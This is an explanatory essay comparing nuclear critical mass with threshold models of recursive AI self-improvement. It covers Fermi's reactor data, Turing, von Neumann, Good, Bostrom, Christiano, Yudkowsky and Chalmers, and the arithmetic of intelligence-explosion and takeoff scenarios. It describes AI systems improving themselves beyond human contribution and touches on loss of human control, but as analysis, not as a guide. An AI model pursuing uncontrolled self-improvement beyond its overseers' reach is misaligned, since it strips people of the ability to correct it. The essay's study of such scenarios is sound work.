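# Critical-mass and threshold models of self-improving systems

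## Critical mass in a nuclear reactor, and the analogy with minds and machines

Critical-mass models of self-improvement describe recursive self-improvement, in which improvements to a system raise its ability to produce further improvements, with or without human help. The usual example is an AI system that helps its makers build a better one. In these models, progress depends on whether one quantity is above or below a threshold. Below the threshold, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, and progress dies away unless someone keeps supplying it from outside. Above it, each improvement leads to more than one, and progress multiplies.

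The idea of critical mass comes from nuclear physics. A small heap of uranium does almost nothing, but a large enough heap of the same material, in the right arrangement, can sustain a chain reaction. Physicists know which quantity determines whether it will, and they can measure how close a given heap is to the threshold. In 1942 a team in Chicago did this well enough to predict the crossing. The claim that AI research has a critical point is similar, and the Chicago reactor suggests what evidence would support it, namely a known deciding quantity and a way to measure how close AI research is to the threshold.

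### The multiplication factor

A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, and the rest escape through the surface or are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. More generally, k is the average number of new events that each event causes in the next generation.

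One neutron in a reactor produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation and k² in the one after, so the total over all generations is S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ⋯. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). The total, including the first neutron, is therefore 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The formula works only for k below 1. At k = 1, each generation adds another neutron on average, and the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and at k = 1.1 one neutron becomes nearly 14,000 after a hundred generations. Engineers call a system subcritical below k = 1, critical at 1 and supercritical above it.

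A worked example in the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a handbook of reactor fundamentals, starts with 100 neutrons in a reactor with k = 0.6. The next generations have 60, 36 and 22, and by the eleventh none are left. If a source adds 100 neutrons every generation, the population settles at 250. At k = 0.986, the same source would hold it at about 71 times the number added per generation. A subcritical system can thus be very productive as long as an outside source keeps supplying it, so high activity alone does not show that the system has passed the threshold. Output also rises much more steeply as k approaches 1. Raising k from 0.50 to 0.51 increases output by 2 per cent, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it.

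Because k is an average, a single chain can die out by chance even in a supercritical system. If the number of successors per neutron follows a Poisson distribution (the simplest assumption), a chain that starts from one neutron at k = 1.0006 has roughly one chance in 800 of continuing forever. The reaction in a uranium reactor still grows at that value, because uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously and start new chains.

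### Why mass is only a proxy

Mass matters because neutrons leak out through the surface. A bigger heap has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The Department of Energy distinguishes two versions of k. The infinite multiplication factor, k∞, accounts only for losses to absorption, as if the heap were infinitely large. The effective multiplication factor also accounts for leakage, and it must reach 1 for the reaction to sustain itself. A material with k∞ below 1 has no critical mass, because no amount of it will sustain a reaction.

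The critical radius of a bare sphere of uniform material is approximately R = πL/√(k∞ − 1), where L, the migration length, measures how far a neutron gets from its origin before something absorbs it. Data from Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, illustrate this formula. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in the autumn of 1942 by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of them with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide inside. The graphite slows the neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the pile and the tests on its materials.

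Two of those tests used the same oxide lumps at the same spacing and differed only in the brand of graphite. One brand gave k∞ = 1.032 and the other 1.039. With the migration lengths that Fermi's colleagues estimated, the formula gives critical radii of about 4.7 and 4.1 metres, so the sphere with the poorer graphite would need about 50% more uranium. The difference of 0.007 in k∞ alone would increase the uranium needed by about a third, and the poorer graphite's longer migration length accounts for the rest. Such a small difference in k∞ has a large effect because the critical mass depends on the amount by which k∞ exceeds 1, which is also small.

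Doubling the density of the material halves the distance neutrons travel between collisions, so the critical radius halves and the critical mass falls to a quarter. Enrichment, meaning a larger share of uranium-235, raises k∞ and so lowers the critical mass. A reflector, a surrounding layer that scatters escaping neutrons back in, also lowers it without changing the fuel. A sphere leaks fewer neutrons than any other shape of the same volume. Chicago Pile-1 ended up as a flattened sphere with half-axes of 309 and 388 centimetres, and Fermi calculated that it leaked like a sphere 355 centimetres in radius, which would have held about 4 per cent less material.

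In the finished pile, too, criticality depended on more than mass. Its operators controlled it with strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, and inserting any one strip made the pile subcritical with all the bricks and uranium still in place. Air in the structure also absorbs some neutrons, and Fermi noted that the operators occasionally had to shift a rod by a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. So "the critical mass" is shorthand for the mass at which k reaches 1 with everything else fixed. If anything else changes, so does the mass needed to reach k = 1.

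Criticality concerns whether a reactor's activity grows and doesn't measure how much activity there is. A reactor can be critical at a few watts or even less, according to lecture notes from MIT. Chicago Pile-1 reached about half a watt on its first run, on 2 December 1942, and some 200 watts ten days later, when the team stopped because they feared the radiation outside the building.

### Generation time and delayed neutrons

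How fast a supercritical system grows depends on k and on the generation time, which is how long one pass round the loop takes. With k = 1.0006, a population doubles in about 1,155 generations. If each generation lasted a thousandth of a second, the population would double in little more than a second, too fast for anyone to control the pile by sliding cadmium strips in and out by hand.

Operators can control a reactor because a small share of its neutrons arrive late. Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at once. The rest are delayed and come from the later decay of fragments of the split nucleus. The Department of Energy gives the delayed share as 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. The fragments fall into six groups with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute. Weighted by the groups' shares, the average delay is about 13 seconds for delayed neutrons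 and about 0.08 seconds for all neutrons. The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, therefore determine how quickly the whole reaction changes, as long as it cannot keep going without them.

The chain reaction cannot grow without delayed neutrons while k exceeds 1 by less than about β, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. In this range, the handbook's formula for the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) is (β − ρ)/(λρ). Here ρ = (k − 1)/k is the relative excess over the threshold, and λ is the rate at which the fragments that emit delayed neutrons decay, roughly 0.08 to 0.1 per second. For k = 1.0006, the time is between 98 and 123 seconds.

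Fermi reported that the pile, with all the cadmium out, doubled its activity about every minute and had a relaxation time of about two minutes. Activity changed much more slowly near the critical point. With one control strip a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Operators could therefore run the pile without hurry. They pulled the last strip all the way out, waited a few minutes for the activity to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to about its critical position.

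All this changes once ρ reaches β, at a k of about 1.0065 for uranium-235. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is, in the engineers' term, prompt critical. The Department of Energy warns that power in such a reactor could rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second. The handbook also makes clear that nothing jumps at this point. The growth time shortens smoothly as k rises, and prompt criticality only marks where one time scale gives way to another. Chicago Pile-1 had used up less than a tenth of its margin. A reactor thus has one value of k at which activity starts to grow and another, slightly higher, at which the growth becomes too fast to control, and people who speak loosely of "going critical" tend to run the two together. (Whether AI progress has anything like delayed neutrons is a question about its generation time, and a separate one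 from whether it has a threshold.)

The reaction can also alter k while it runs, so a measured value of k describes the system only at the time of measurement. At very low power the reaction has no such effect, according to the MIT notes, but above a certain level the fuel and its surroundings warm up, which lowers k in many designs. Fission also leads to xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons. After a reactor shuts down, its xenon continues to build up for about ten hours and can leave k too low for a restart until enough of it has decayed.

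### How Fermi's team forecast the critical layer

To avoid reaching the threshold by accident, the team placed a small indium foil near the pile's centre each night as the pile grew, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Spontaneous fission in the uranium supplied a small number of starting neutrons, so the foil's radioactivity showed how strongly the pile multiplied them.

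That number, A, was hard to extrapolate because it goes to infinity at the critical point. Fermi used R²/A instead, where R is the effective radius of the pile so far. In a lattice with k∞ of exactly 1, the activity at the centre would grow as the square of the radius, so R²/A would stay constant. In a better lattice, A grows faster than R², so R²/A falls, reaching zero when the pile goes critical. Smyth explained the method to the public in much the same terms in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project.

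The table lists some of Fermi's readings. The last column adds a simple forecast of the layer at which a straight line through that row's reading and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
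| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi estimated that the critical point was at about the 56th layer. The team added one more layer and stopped. Long before this, they had inserted cadmium strips as a precaution, and they removed the strips once a day to check how close the reactor was to critical.

The early forecasts come out too low because the pile narrowed towards the top, so later layers added less to its effective radius than earlier ones did. An error in this direction was at least safe. Plotting the same readings against effective radius instead of layer number removes most of the error. A line through the readings at layers 25 and 36 then gives a critical radius of 345 centimetres, within about 2 per cent of the true one, with twenty layers still to lay.

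Someone who saw only the column for A would have seen activity rise nearly three-hundredfold between layers 15 and 54, faster and faster, even though the pile was subcritical the whole time. If the team had stopped adding bricks at layer 54, the activity would have levelled off.

Reactor operators still do much the same thing. They pull out the control rods in steps, let the neutron count settle after each step, and plot the inverse of the count. In the Department of Energy's example, the count rises from 50 to 500 per second over 12 inches of withdrawal, and extending the plot to zero predicts criticality at about 13 inches. Operators have to wait longer after each step as k approaches 1, because each disturbance takes more generations to die out.

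A second forecast was less accurate. It relied on values of k∞ that the team had measured for each kind of lattice in smaller test piles before building the full one. From the size at which the full pile went critical, Fermi concluded that these values were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004. By the formula for the bare sphere, even that small an error changes the critical volume by about 10 per cent. Smyth adds that the pile went critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates.

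Fermi gives the often-repeated figure of about 1.0006 for the finished pile with all the cadmium out. Smyth and the Nuclear Museum's account of the experiment give the same figure, but Smyth was working from a report by Fermi, so the agreement is weak evidence. The growth rate is better evidence. With λ at 0.1 per second, the handbook's formula gives an excess of about 0.0007 for the reported doubling time of one minute and 0.0005 for the reported relaxation time of two minutes. Both are close to the 0.0006 in Fermi's figure, which supports it.

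### Turing's subcritical and supercritical minds

Eight years later, Alan Turing applied the idea of critical mass to thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, which he traced to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century writing about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. Turing restated the objection as the claim that when someone injects an idea into a machine, it reacts for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared this to an atomic pile below the critical size, in which the disturbance caused by a neutron entering from outside dies away. If the pile is made big enough, he wrote, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

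Turing then asked whether minds have a counterpart to this, and thought that human minds seem to. In his view, most are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, fewer than one idea in response. A minority are supercritical, and in these a single idea may lead to a whole theory, as the first ideas it produces lead to further ones. He thought animals' minds were very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical computer.

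Turing did not offer the analogy as proof. A few lines later he described it and a neighboring analogy as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments, so it would be unfair to attack it as a failed theory. A detailed comparison with an atomic pile is still useful because later writers have relied on the analogy more heavily than Turing did.

In Turing's analogy, the neutron clearly corresponds to an idea, and k to the average number of ideas that one idea prompts in reply. Turing stated the condition more exactly than many later writers did, as an average per event with a critical value of 1, just as in a reactor. He didn't say how to count ideas, which, unlike neutrons, differ enormously in worth. As the test stands, somebody who answers every remark with two silly ones would pass it, though Turing's mention of a "theory" suggests that he had better replies in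 mind. Measuring k for a mind would require specifying which replies count, and the same mind could be supercritical with one choice of unit and subcritical with another.

The pile's size has no settled counterpart in minds or machines. Storage capacity is one candidate, though Turing never connected it with the critical size. He discussed it in the same section while estimating the work of programming a machine to do well in his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He put the brain's capacity at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, leaning towards the lower values, and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the machine. Size matters in a pile because it reduces leakage, so the counterpart might instead be something that keeps ideas from getting lost, such as memory or sustained attention. Education is another possibility. Until a counterpart is chosen,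 nobody can increase it step by step and plot the effect, as can be done with a pile.

Turing's analogy also leaves out the generation time. His supercritical pile ends in destruction, which fits a reactor well beyond prompt critical but not the one Fermi's team ran, where the activity doubled every minute until the safety rods dropped in. Turing says some people are supercritical too, and their chains of ideas produce theories and then, presumably, stop. Something must bring k down again, as heat and xenon do in a reactor, though he doesn't say what.

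The largest difference between Turing's analogy and recursive self-improvement is that a self-improving system's output improves the system itself. A neutron passes through the pile without moving its bricks, and an idea in Turing's analogy leads to other ideas without making the mind better at having them. A closer physical analogy would be a pile whose neutrons added more bricks to it.

The analogy can therefore be applied to AI in two ways. If an improvement is like a neutron, growth depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one other, and k can stay the same throughout. If an improvement is like a brick, each one raises k, and a system that started out subcritical could cross the threshold through its own improvements. Turing's passage allows both readings, since he refers to the size of the pile and also to the number of ideas in reply. John von Neumann's notion of a critical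 complexity and I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines are closer to the second reading, because both start from a level that the system has to reach.

On either reading, the problem of units remains, because nobody can count improvements to an AI system as one counts neutrons. Economists avoid such problems by using elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent better AI raises the output of AI research by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes the next AI 1.2 per cent better. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.6, so the first 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of 0.6 per cent. In this simplest case k is 0.6, and the improvements shrink with each generation, adding up to 2.5 per cent including the original.

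## Thresholds defined as a level of ability

Many claims about self-improving AI name a level threshold, an amount of ability or complexity that the system must reach before its improvements start to multiply. A feedback threshold instead sets how strongly one improvement must contribute to the next, whatever the level of ability. Both can describe the same event. In a nuclear pile that added bricks to itself, for example, the critical number of bricks would be the number at which k, the neutron multiplication factor, reaches 1. But a level is a threshold only if something in the system's dynamics changes there, and anyone who proposes one has to say what changes. If nothing changes, the level is a milestone that people may notice or celebrate.

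### What has to change at the level

A simple equation from population biology, dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x), has a real level threshold. Here x is the population as a share of the most its habitat can support, and a is the threshold, which lies between 0 and 1. Below a, the animals are too scattered to find mates and their numbers fall. Growth per head is (x − a)(1 − x), which is negative below a and positive between a and 1. With a = 0.3, a population that starts at 0.29 dies out, while one that starts at 0.31 grows to fill the habitat.

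The two populations look alike for some time. Close to a, the distance from a grows exponentially at a rate of a(1 − a), or 0.21 per unit of time, so it doubles about every 3.3 units. A distance of 0.01 takes roughly 11 units to grow to 0.1.

Without the factor (x − a), the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x), and 0.3 is only a milestone. Growth per head is 0.71 at x = 0.29 and 0.69 at x = 0.31, and populations starting at either level fill the habitat. This suggests testing any proposed threshold by starting the system just below and just above it, without outside help, and checking whether the two runs end in different places.

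Outside help can lower the threshold or remove it. If animals migrate in at a constant rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the threshold falls from 0.3 to about 0.25. At a rate of 0.02, the threshold disappears, and the population grows from zero past 0.3 to its maximum. AI research has always had a similar inflow from human researchers. A level threshold for AI could therefore be real, in the sense that progress would die out below it if the humans left, but not be visible in the record of a project where they stay.

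### Von Neumann's critical size and Eigen's error threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Factory machines make things simpler than themselves, but organisms have offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex descendants. He concluded that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, if the arrangement is right, automata can build others more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive.

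Von Neumann defined his threshold in terms of "complication", by which he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, rather than how intricate the object is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his explanation. He expressed the critical size as a minimum number of parts but never gave the number. His reason for a threshold is much clearer, because he worked out a design for a machine that can build a copy of itself. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. The tape describes all three devices. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new set of devices from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the result. Because the machine both follows the tape as instructions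 and duplicates it, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

A machine that lacks one of these parts makes only machines simpler than itself, so each generation is simpler than the last. With all of the parts, a machine can also pass on changes. An error in the part of the tape that describes an additional device produces a working variant that passes the change to its own offspring, while damage to the three basic devices usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

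Watching an automaton build a working copy of itself would show that it had reached the critical size. Zhang and colleagues mention later designs, by Christopher Langton and others, that reproduce with far less machinery because they leave out the universal constructor. These designs cannot build arbitrary variants. Self-reproduction thus stops complexity from declining but is not enough to increase it.

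Copying also has to be accurate, and the chemist Manfred Eigen derived an exact threshold for this in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose one sequence copies itself s times as fast as its rivals, and each site in it has a probability u of being copied wrongly. A copy of L sites is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). For each copy that a rival makes, the fast sequence makes s copies, of which about s·e^(−uL) are perfect. The sequence survives only while that number is above 1, so L must stay below about ln(s)/u.

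With s = 2 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 690 sites. If one ignores the rare errors that restore the original, the fast sequence makes up 81 per cent of a large population at a length of 100 sites, 21 per cent at 500 and 0.3 per cent at 690, and it disappears at 700.

The number s·e^(−uL) is a multiplication factor relative to the rivals. Eigen's threshold is a level, in this case the maximum length L, and its exact value is the length at which the factor falls to 1. Like a critical mass, it changes with other conditions. Halving the error rate u doubles the maximum length, while raising s from 2 to 10 only a little more than triples it.

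Eigen's limit also creates a puzzle about how accurate copying began, because the machinery that reduces errors takes up space in the genome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proofreading enzyme needs 3,000 sites and cuts the error rate to 0.0001. A genome that already has the enzyme can hold about 6,900 sites, so it persists. A genome without it can't grow past 690 sites, which is too few to encode the enzyme. The chemistry is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the starting point, as it does in the equation with a.

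### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's idea to large language models. Their threshold is a level of introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. They claim informally that errors accumulate and progress stalls below a critical level of this capacity, and that each round brings a genuine gain at or above it. Their formal conjecture is weaker. It holds that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first version already has an introspective architecture, and they explicitly do not claim that performance will improve steadily.

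The architecture resembles von Neumann's automaton. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work with a complete copy of its own text. The program that Zhang and colleagues construct recovers its text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, and passes the result to an evaluator. A modifier then writes the program's successor.

Their first theorem is that such a program can turn into any other program through a finite chain of these steps. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible strings in order, then a last step that outputs the target program. The theorem therefore covers bad programs as well as good ones and has no bearing on improvement.

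Even as a statement about what a program can turn into, the theorem shows only that some choice of modifier leads to each target. By the paper's definitions, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its successor. A program whose modifier returns the text unchanged fits the definition of an introspective program, but it can only produce itself. The proof avoids this case by substituting a different modifier. The self-copying program also refutes the upper half of the informal claim, because it has the whole architecture and never gets better. Zhang and colleagues accept that performance depends on the evaluator, the modifier and the objective.

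The lower half rests on a second theorem. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a finite system can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself, with nobody supplying its code, it must contain a description of itself and something that reads it. But a system can improve without being able to make every conceivable edit, and an ordinary program can read its own source file from a disk. Zhang and colleagues class a system that gets its code this way as dependent on outside support. Under that definition, their threshold separates systems that contain their own description from systems that look it up, and the proof gives no reason to think that looking it up slows improvement.

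A third theorem applies on both sides of the threshold: no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Even an introspective system therefore has to judge its successors by trying them out for a limited time.

Zhang and colleagues assess current language models on four abilities: modelling oneself, predicting one's own behaviour, detecting one's own errors and correcting them. They rate the models as partial, weak, unreliable and shallow on these, but offer no scale or pass mark, and they leave open whether the transition is sharp or gradual. Their main evidence that models fall short is that self-revision tends to stall after a few rounds. But they also describe model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety, and say this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. A stall alone is therefore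 poor evidence that a system lacks introspection.

### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good based his threshold on the ability to design machines rather than copy them. In a 1965 essay, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His threshold is thus the best human performance in every intellectual field, which one could test by comparing the machine with the best people in each. But his argument depends only on skill at designing machines, which a machine could have while being worse than people at other intellectual activities, such as writing poetry.

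The human level is usually said to matter because humans build the first self-improving machine. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay sceptical of the conclusion, gives the reasoning that a system better at AI design than its creators should be able to design an AI better than itself, and that AI should be able to do the same. But the first system can presumably only be counted on to do what its creators did, which was to build a machine as good as itself. Whether it can build a better one depends on how hard the next improvement is.

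Machines can keep designing better successors without setting off an intelligence explosion. If the first successor is 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent and the next 2.5 per cent, with the gains halving each time, no machine in the series is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the similar example of a program that makes other programs faster. It might speed itself up by 20 per cent when first run on its own code, then by 3 per cent, and soon not at all. He also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that repeating the step from each machine to a slightly better one leads to superintelligence. Chalmers explicitly assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine.

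In 1966 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky instead put the threshold at programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". From 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", developed a similar idea called seed AI, a system that its programmers design to understand and rewrite itself. The relevant ability is its skill at improving its own design, and it need not beat humans at anything else. It reaches the threshold when it is skilled enough to keep improving with less and less help from its programmers. Its development would change at that point because the system would then be rewriting the part of itself that makes the improvements.

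Yampolskiy suggests looking for a system that replaces its original algorithm with a different approach, does so several times, and gets better at producing successors each time. He knew of no working example in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues write that no deployed system has convincingly done this since. Yampolskiy also notes that some critics suspect that starting the process takes more than human ability, which would put the required level beyond the programmers who have to build the seed.

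The definition also specifies the level of ability only by its effect. If a seed AI is defined as a system good enough to keep improving itself, then saying that a seed AI will keep improving itself adds no information. The claim becomes informative once someone measures design skill separately and states which score should be enough.

### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that people and the system itself put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom's crossover is the point beyond which the system contributes more of the effort than people do, and in his account strong recursive self-improvement begins there.

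Suppose the outside contribution is 1, the system's own contribution equals its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at 1. The rate of improvement is then 1 + I, and the crossover comes at I = 1. The rate is 1.5 at I = 0.5, 2 at I = 1 and 3 at I = 2, so it rises in a straight line with I, with no jump or bend at the crossover. As a share of I, growth slows from 300 per cent per unit of time to 200 and then 150.

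If recalcitrance rises as the square of I, the rate is still 2 at the crossover, but it drops to 0.75 at I = 2 and to 0.11 at I = 10. By then the system does ten elevenths of the work on itself, yet progress has nearly stopped.

In both cases the crossover is a milestone, and whether growth speeds up or dies down depends on feedback, meaning how the ratio changes as I rises. The crossover still matters for control, because people who withdrew their help after it would remove less than half of the effort. Locating it requires dividing the credit for each improvement between the system and the people working with it, which is hard when they work on the same problem.

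### Full automation of AI research

Good's level becomes more concrete if it refers to AI research alone. The proposed threshold is then the point at which AI systems can do 100 per cent of research tasks. Some analysts regard this as a critical threshold, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A system would reach it if it could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies.

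*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition about cost. It defines AI as able to automate research once it makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. The condition matters because the first system able to do everything might be extremely slow. Forethought considers one that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

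There is good reason to expect a change at 100 per cent automation. Suppose that research consists of many necessary tasks of equal size, that AI does its share instantly, and that people spread themselves over the rest. Automating a share f then speeds research up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50 per cent, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The number of people limits the speed until the share reaches 100 per cent, at which point the research workforce can grow with the software and the computers.

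Removing the human limit doesn't guarantee that growth will sustain itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* says the feedback loop might converge if research gets harder faster than the automated workforce grows. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and add that some other input could limit the loop.

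Forethought illustrates the problem with a toy model in which AI does all the research from the first day. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The level of automation is the same in both runs, but the number of papers per doubling rises at different rates. Doublings get shorter only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

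One reply is that research probably doesn't get harder that fast. Forethought argues from past data that AI software has improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. This may well be right, but it relies on an estimate of how strong the feedback is to show that the level of ability matters.

The other reply is that full automation would matter even if progress then slowed. Forethought expects automated researchers to outnumber human ones by orders of magnitude soon after the level is reached. It calculates that if the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35 per cent longer than the last, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. These are good reasons to watch for full automation, but a subcritical system given a hard push also produces a large surge that gradually dies away.

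### Partial automation before the level

The other main objection to a level threshold is that AI will change research long before it can do all of it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. By the formula above, research already runs ten times as fast when people still do a tenth of the tasks. Christiano expected the wider effects to be gradual too. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

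He applied the same reasoning to generality, the ability to learn any kind of task, which other writers had proposed as a separate threshold. If generality is very useful, developers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. The first general systems will then be weak, and crossing the threshold will not produce a jump.

Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in a discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published. He mainly replied that feedback loops do not behave this way, and that a pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 acts very differently from one at 1.001. He added that Chicago, too, had an almost critical pile one hour before it had a critical one. A small improvement in the system can therefore make an enormous difference to its output.

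The arithmetic supports both of them, over different periods. Suppose an outside source adds one event per generation, as human researchers might. After 100 generations, the system with k = 0.999 has 95 events in its current generation and the one with k = 1.001 has 105. After 1,000 generations the numbers are about 630 and 1,700, and after 10,000 they are about 1,000 and 22 million. The gap becomes as large as Yudkowsky says, but it takes hundreds of generations to open. That takes seconds if each generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but if each lasts three months, the first hundred alone take 25 years.

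For the change in AI research to be sudden, k would have to rise well past 1 within a few generations, or the generations would have to become very short. After ten generations, the same calculation gives 2 events at k = 0.5 and 113 at k = 1.5. The dispute is therefore about how steeply k rises as AI gets more capable. The Chicago pile is a poor guide to this. It also doesn't show that the approach to a threshold has to be invisible, because Fermi had tracked the pile's approach to the critical point for dozens of layers, even though the last subcritical pile may have existed for only an hour.

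Yudkowsky's evidence for a steep rise is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A fairly small change in brain design, involving few genes, opened up a huge range of abilities at once, so designs with that property exist. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness but AI developers are, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that this difference in circumstances isn't evidence that the intermediate stages exist, but the chimpanzee comparison is a single example, and neither side can get much further with it.

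The order of events since then favours Christiano. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or perhaps an hour, before AI that was great at it. In March 2025 Forethought reported that AI researchers were already using coding assistants and that some felt about twice as productive while programming. Eighteen months later Cunningham and colleagues found signs that AI was speeding up AI research but judged that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. If coding assistants count as mediocre self-improvement, that stage has lasted far longer than a month. A quick final stretch is still possible, since a loop with a steadily rising k would also look unremarkable for most of its course.

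*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a judgement of how long AI might take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of AI research to being able to do all of it, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. It gives about a 10 per cent chance that this takes less than a year, 30 per cent that it takes less than three years and 70 per cent that it takes less than ten. On those numbers, AI research would most likely be partly automated for several years, and the feedback would grow stronger throughout.

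## Thresholds defined as the strength of feedback

The idea of a feedback threshold, set by how much each improvement contributes to the next, began as an assumption in a philosophical argument. Economists have since defined it exactly in their models of research.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good's argument that machines will design ever better machines doesn't specify how much better each one has to be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added an assumption called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design something 10 per cent better than anything its designer could. Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, states the thesis as an increase of δ in the designers'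 intelligence yielding an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, intelligence reaches 2.6 times its starting value after ten generations, nearly 11 times after 25 and more than 100 times after 49. Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail is the halving series described earlier (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), in which intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting value.

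Chalmers's thesis is a claim about k, the ratio of each gain to the one before it. Gains that compound can be added on a logarithmic scale, where k = 1 if each gain leads to an equal gain and k = 0.5 if each gain is half the previous one. "An increase of δ yields an increase of δ" therefore puts self-improvement exactly at the critical value of k = 1, and Chalmers's formal version also allows higher values.

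Falling slightly short of the thesis might not matter much. At k = 0.98, a first gain of 10 per cent leads to a total increase of about 117-fold. This exceeds the hundredfold increase that Chalmers mentions as a possible standard for superintelligence, though reaching a hundredfold takes 168 generations instead of 49. At k = 0.9, the same first gain leads to an increase of only 2.6-fold. Chalmers makes the related point that the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

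Shrinking gains don't always have a finite total, either. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent, the second is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on. The total then has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. In practice this is worse than the chain with k = 0.98, even though that chain's total is finite.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each machine to exceed its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. The formal argument survives the objection, but only because it relies entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought his conclusion might depend largely on this thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

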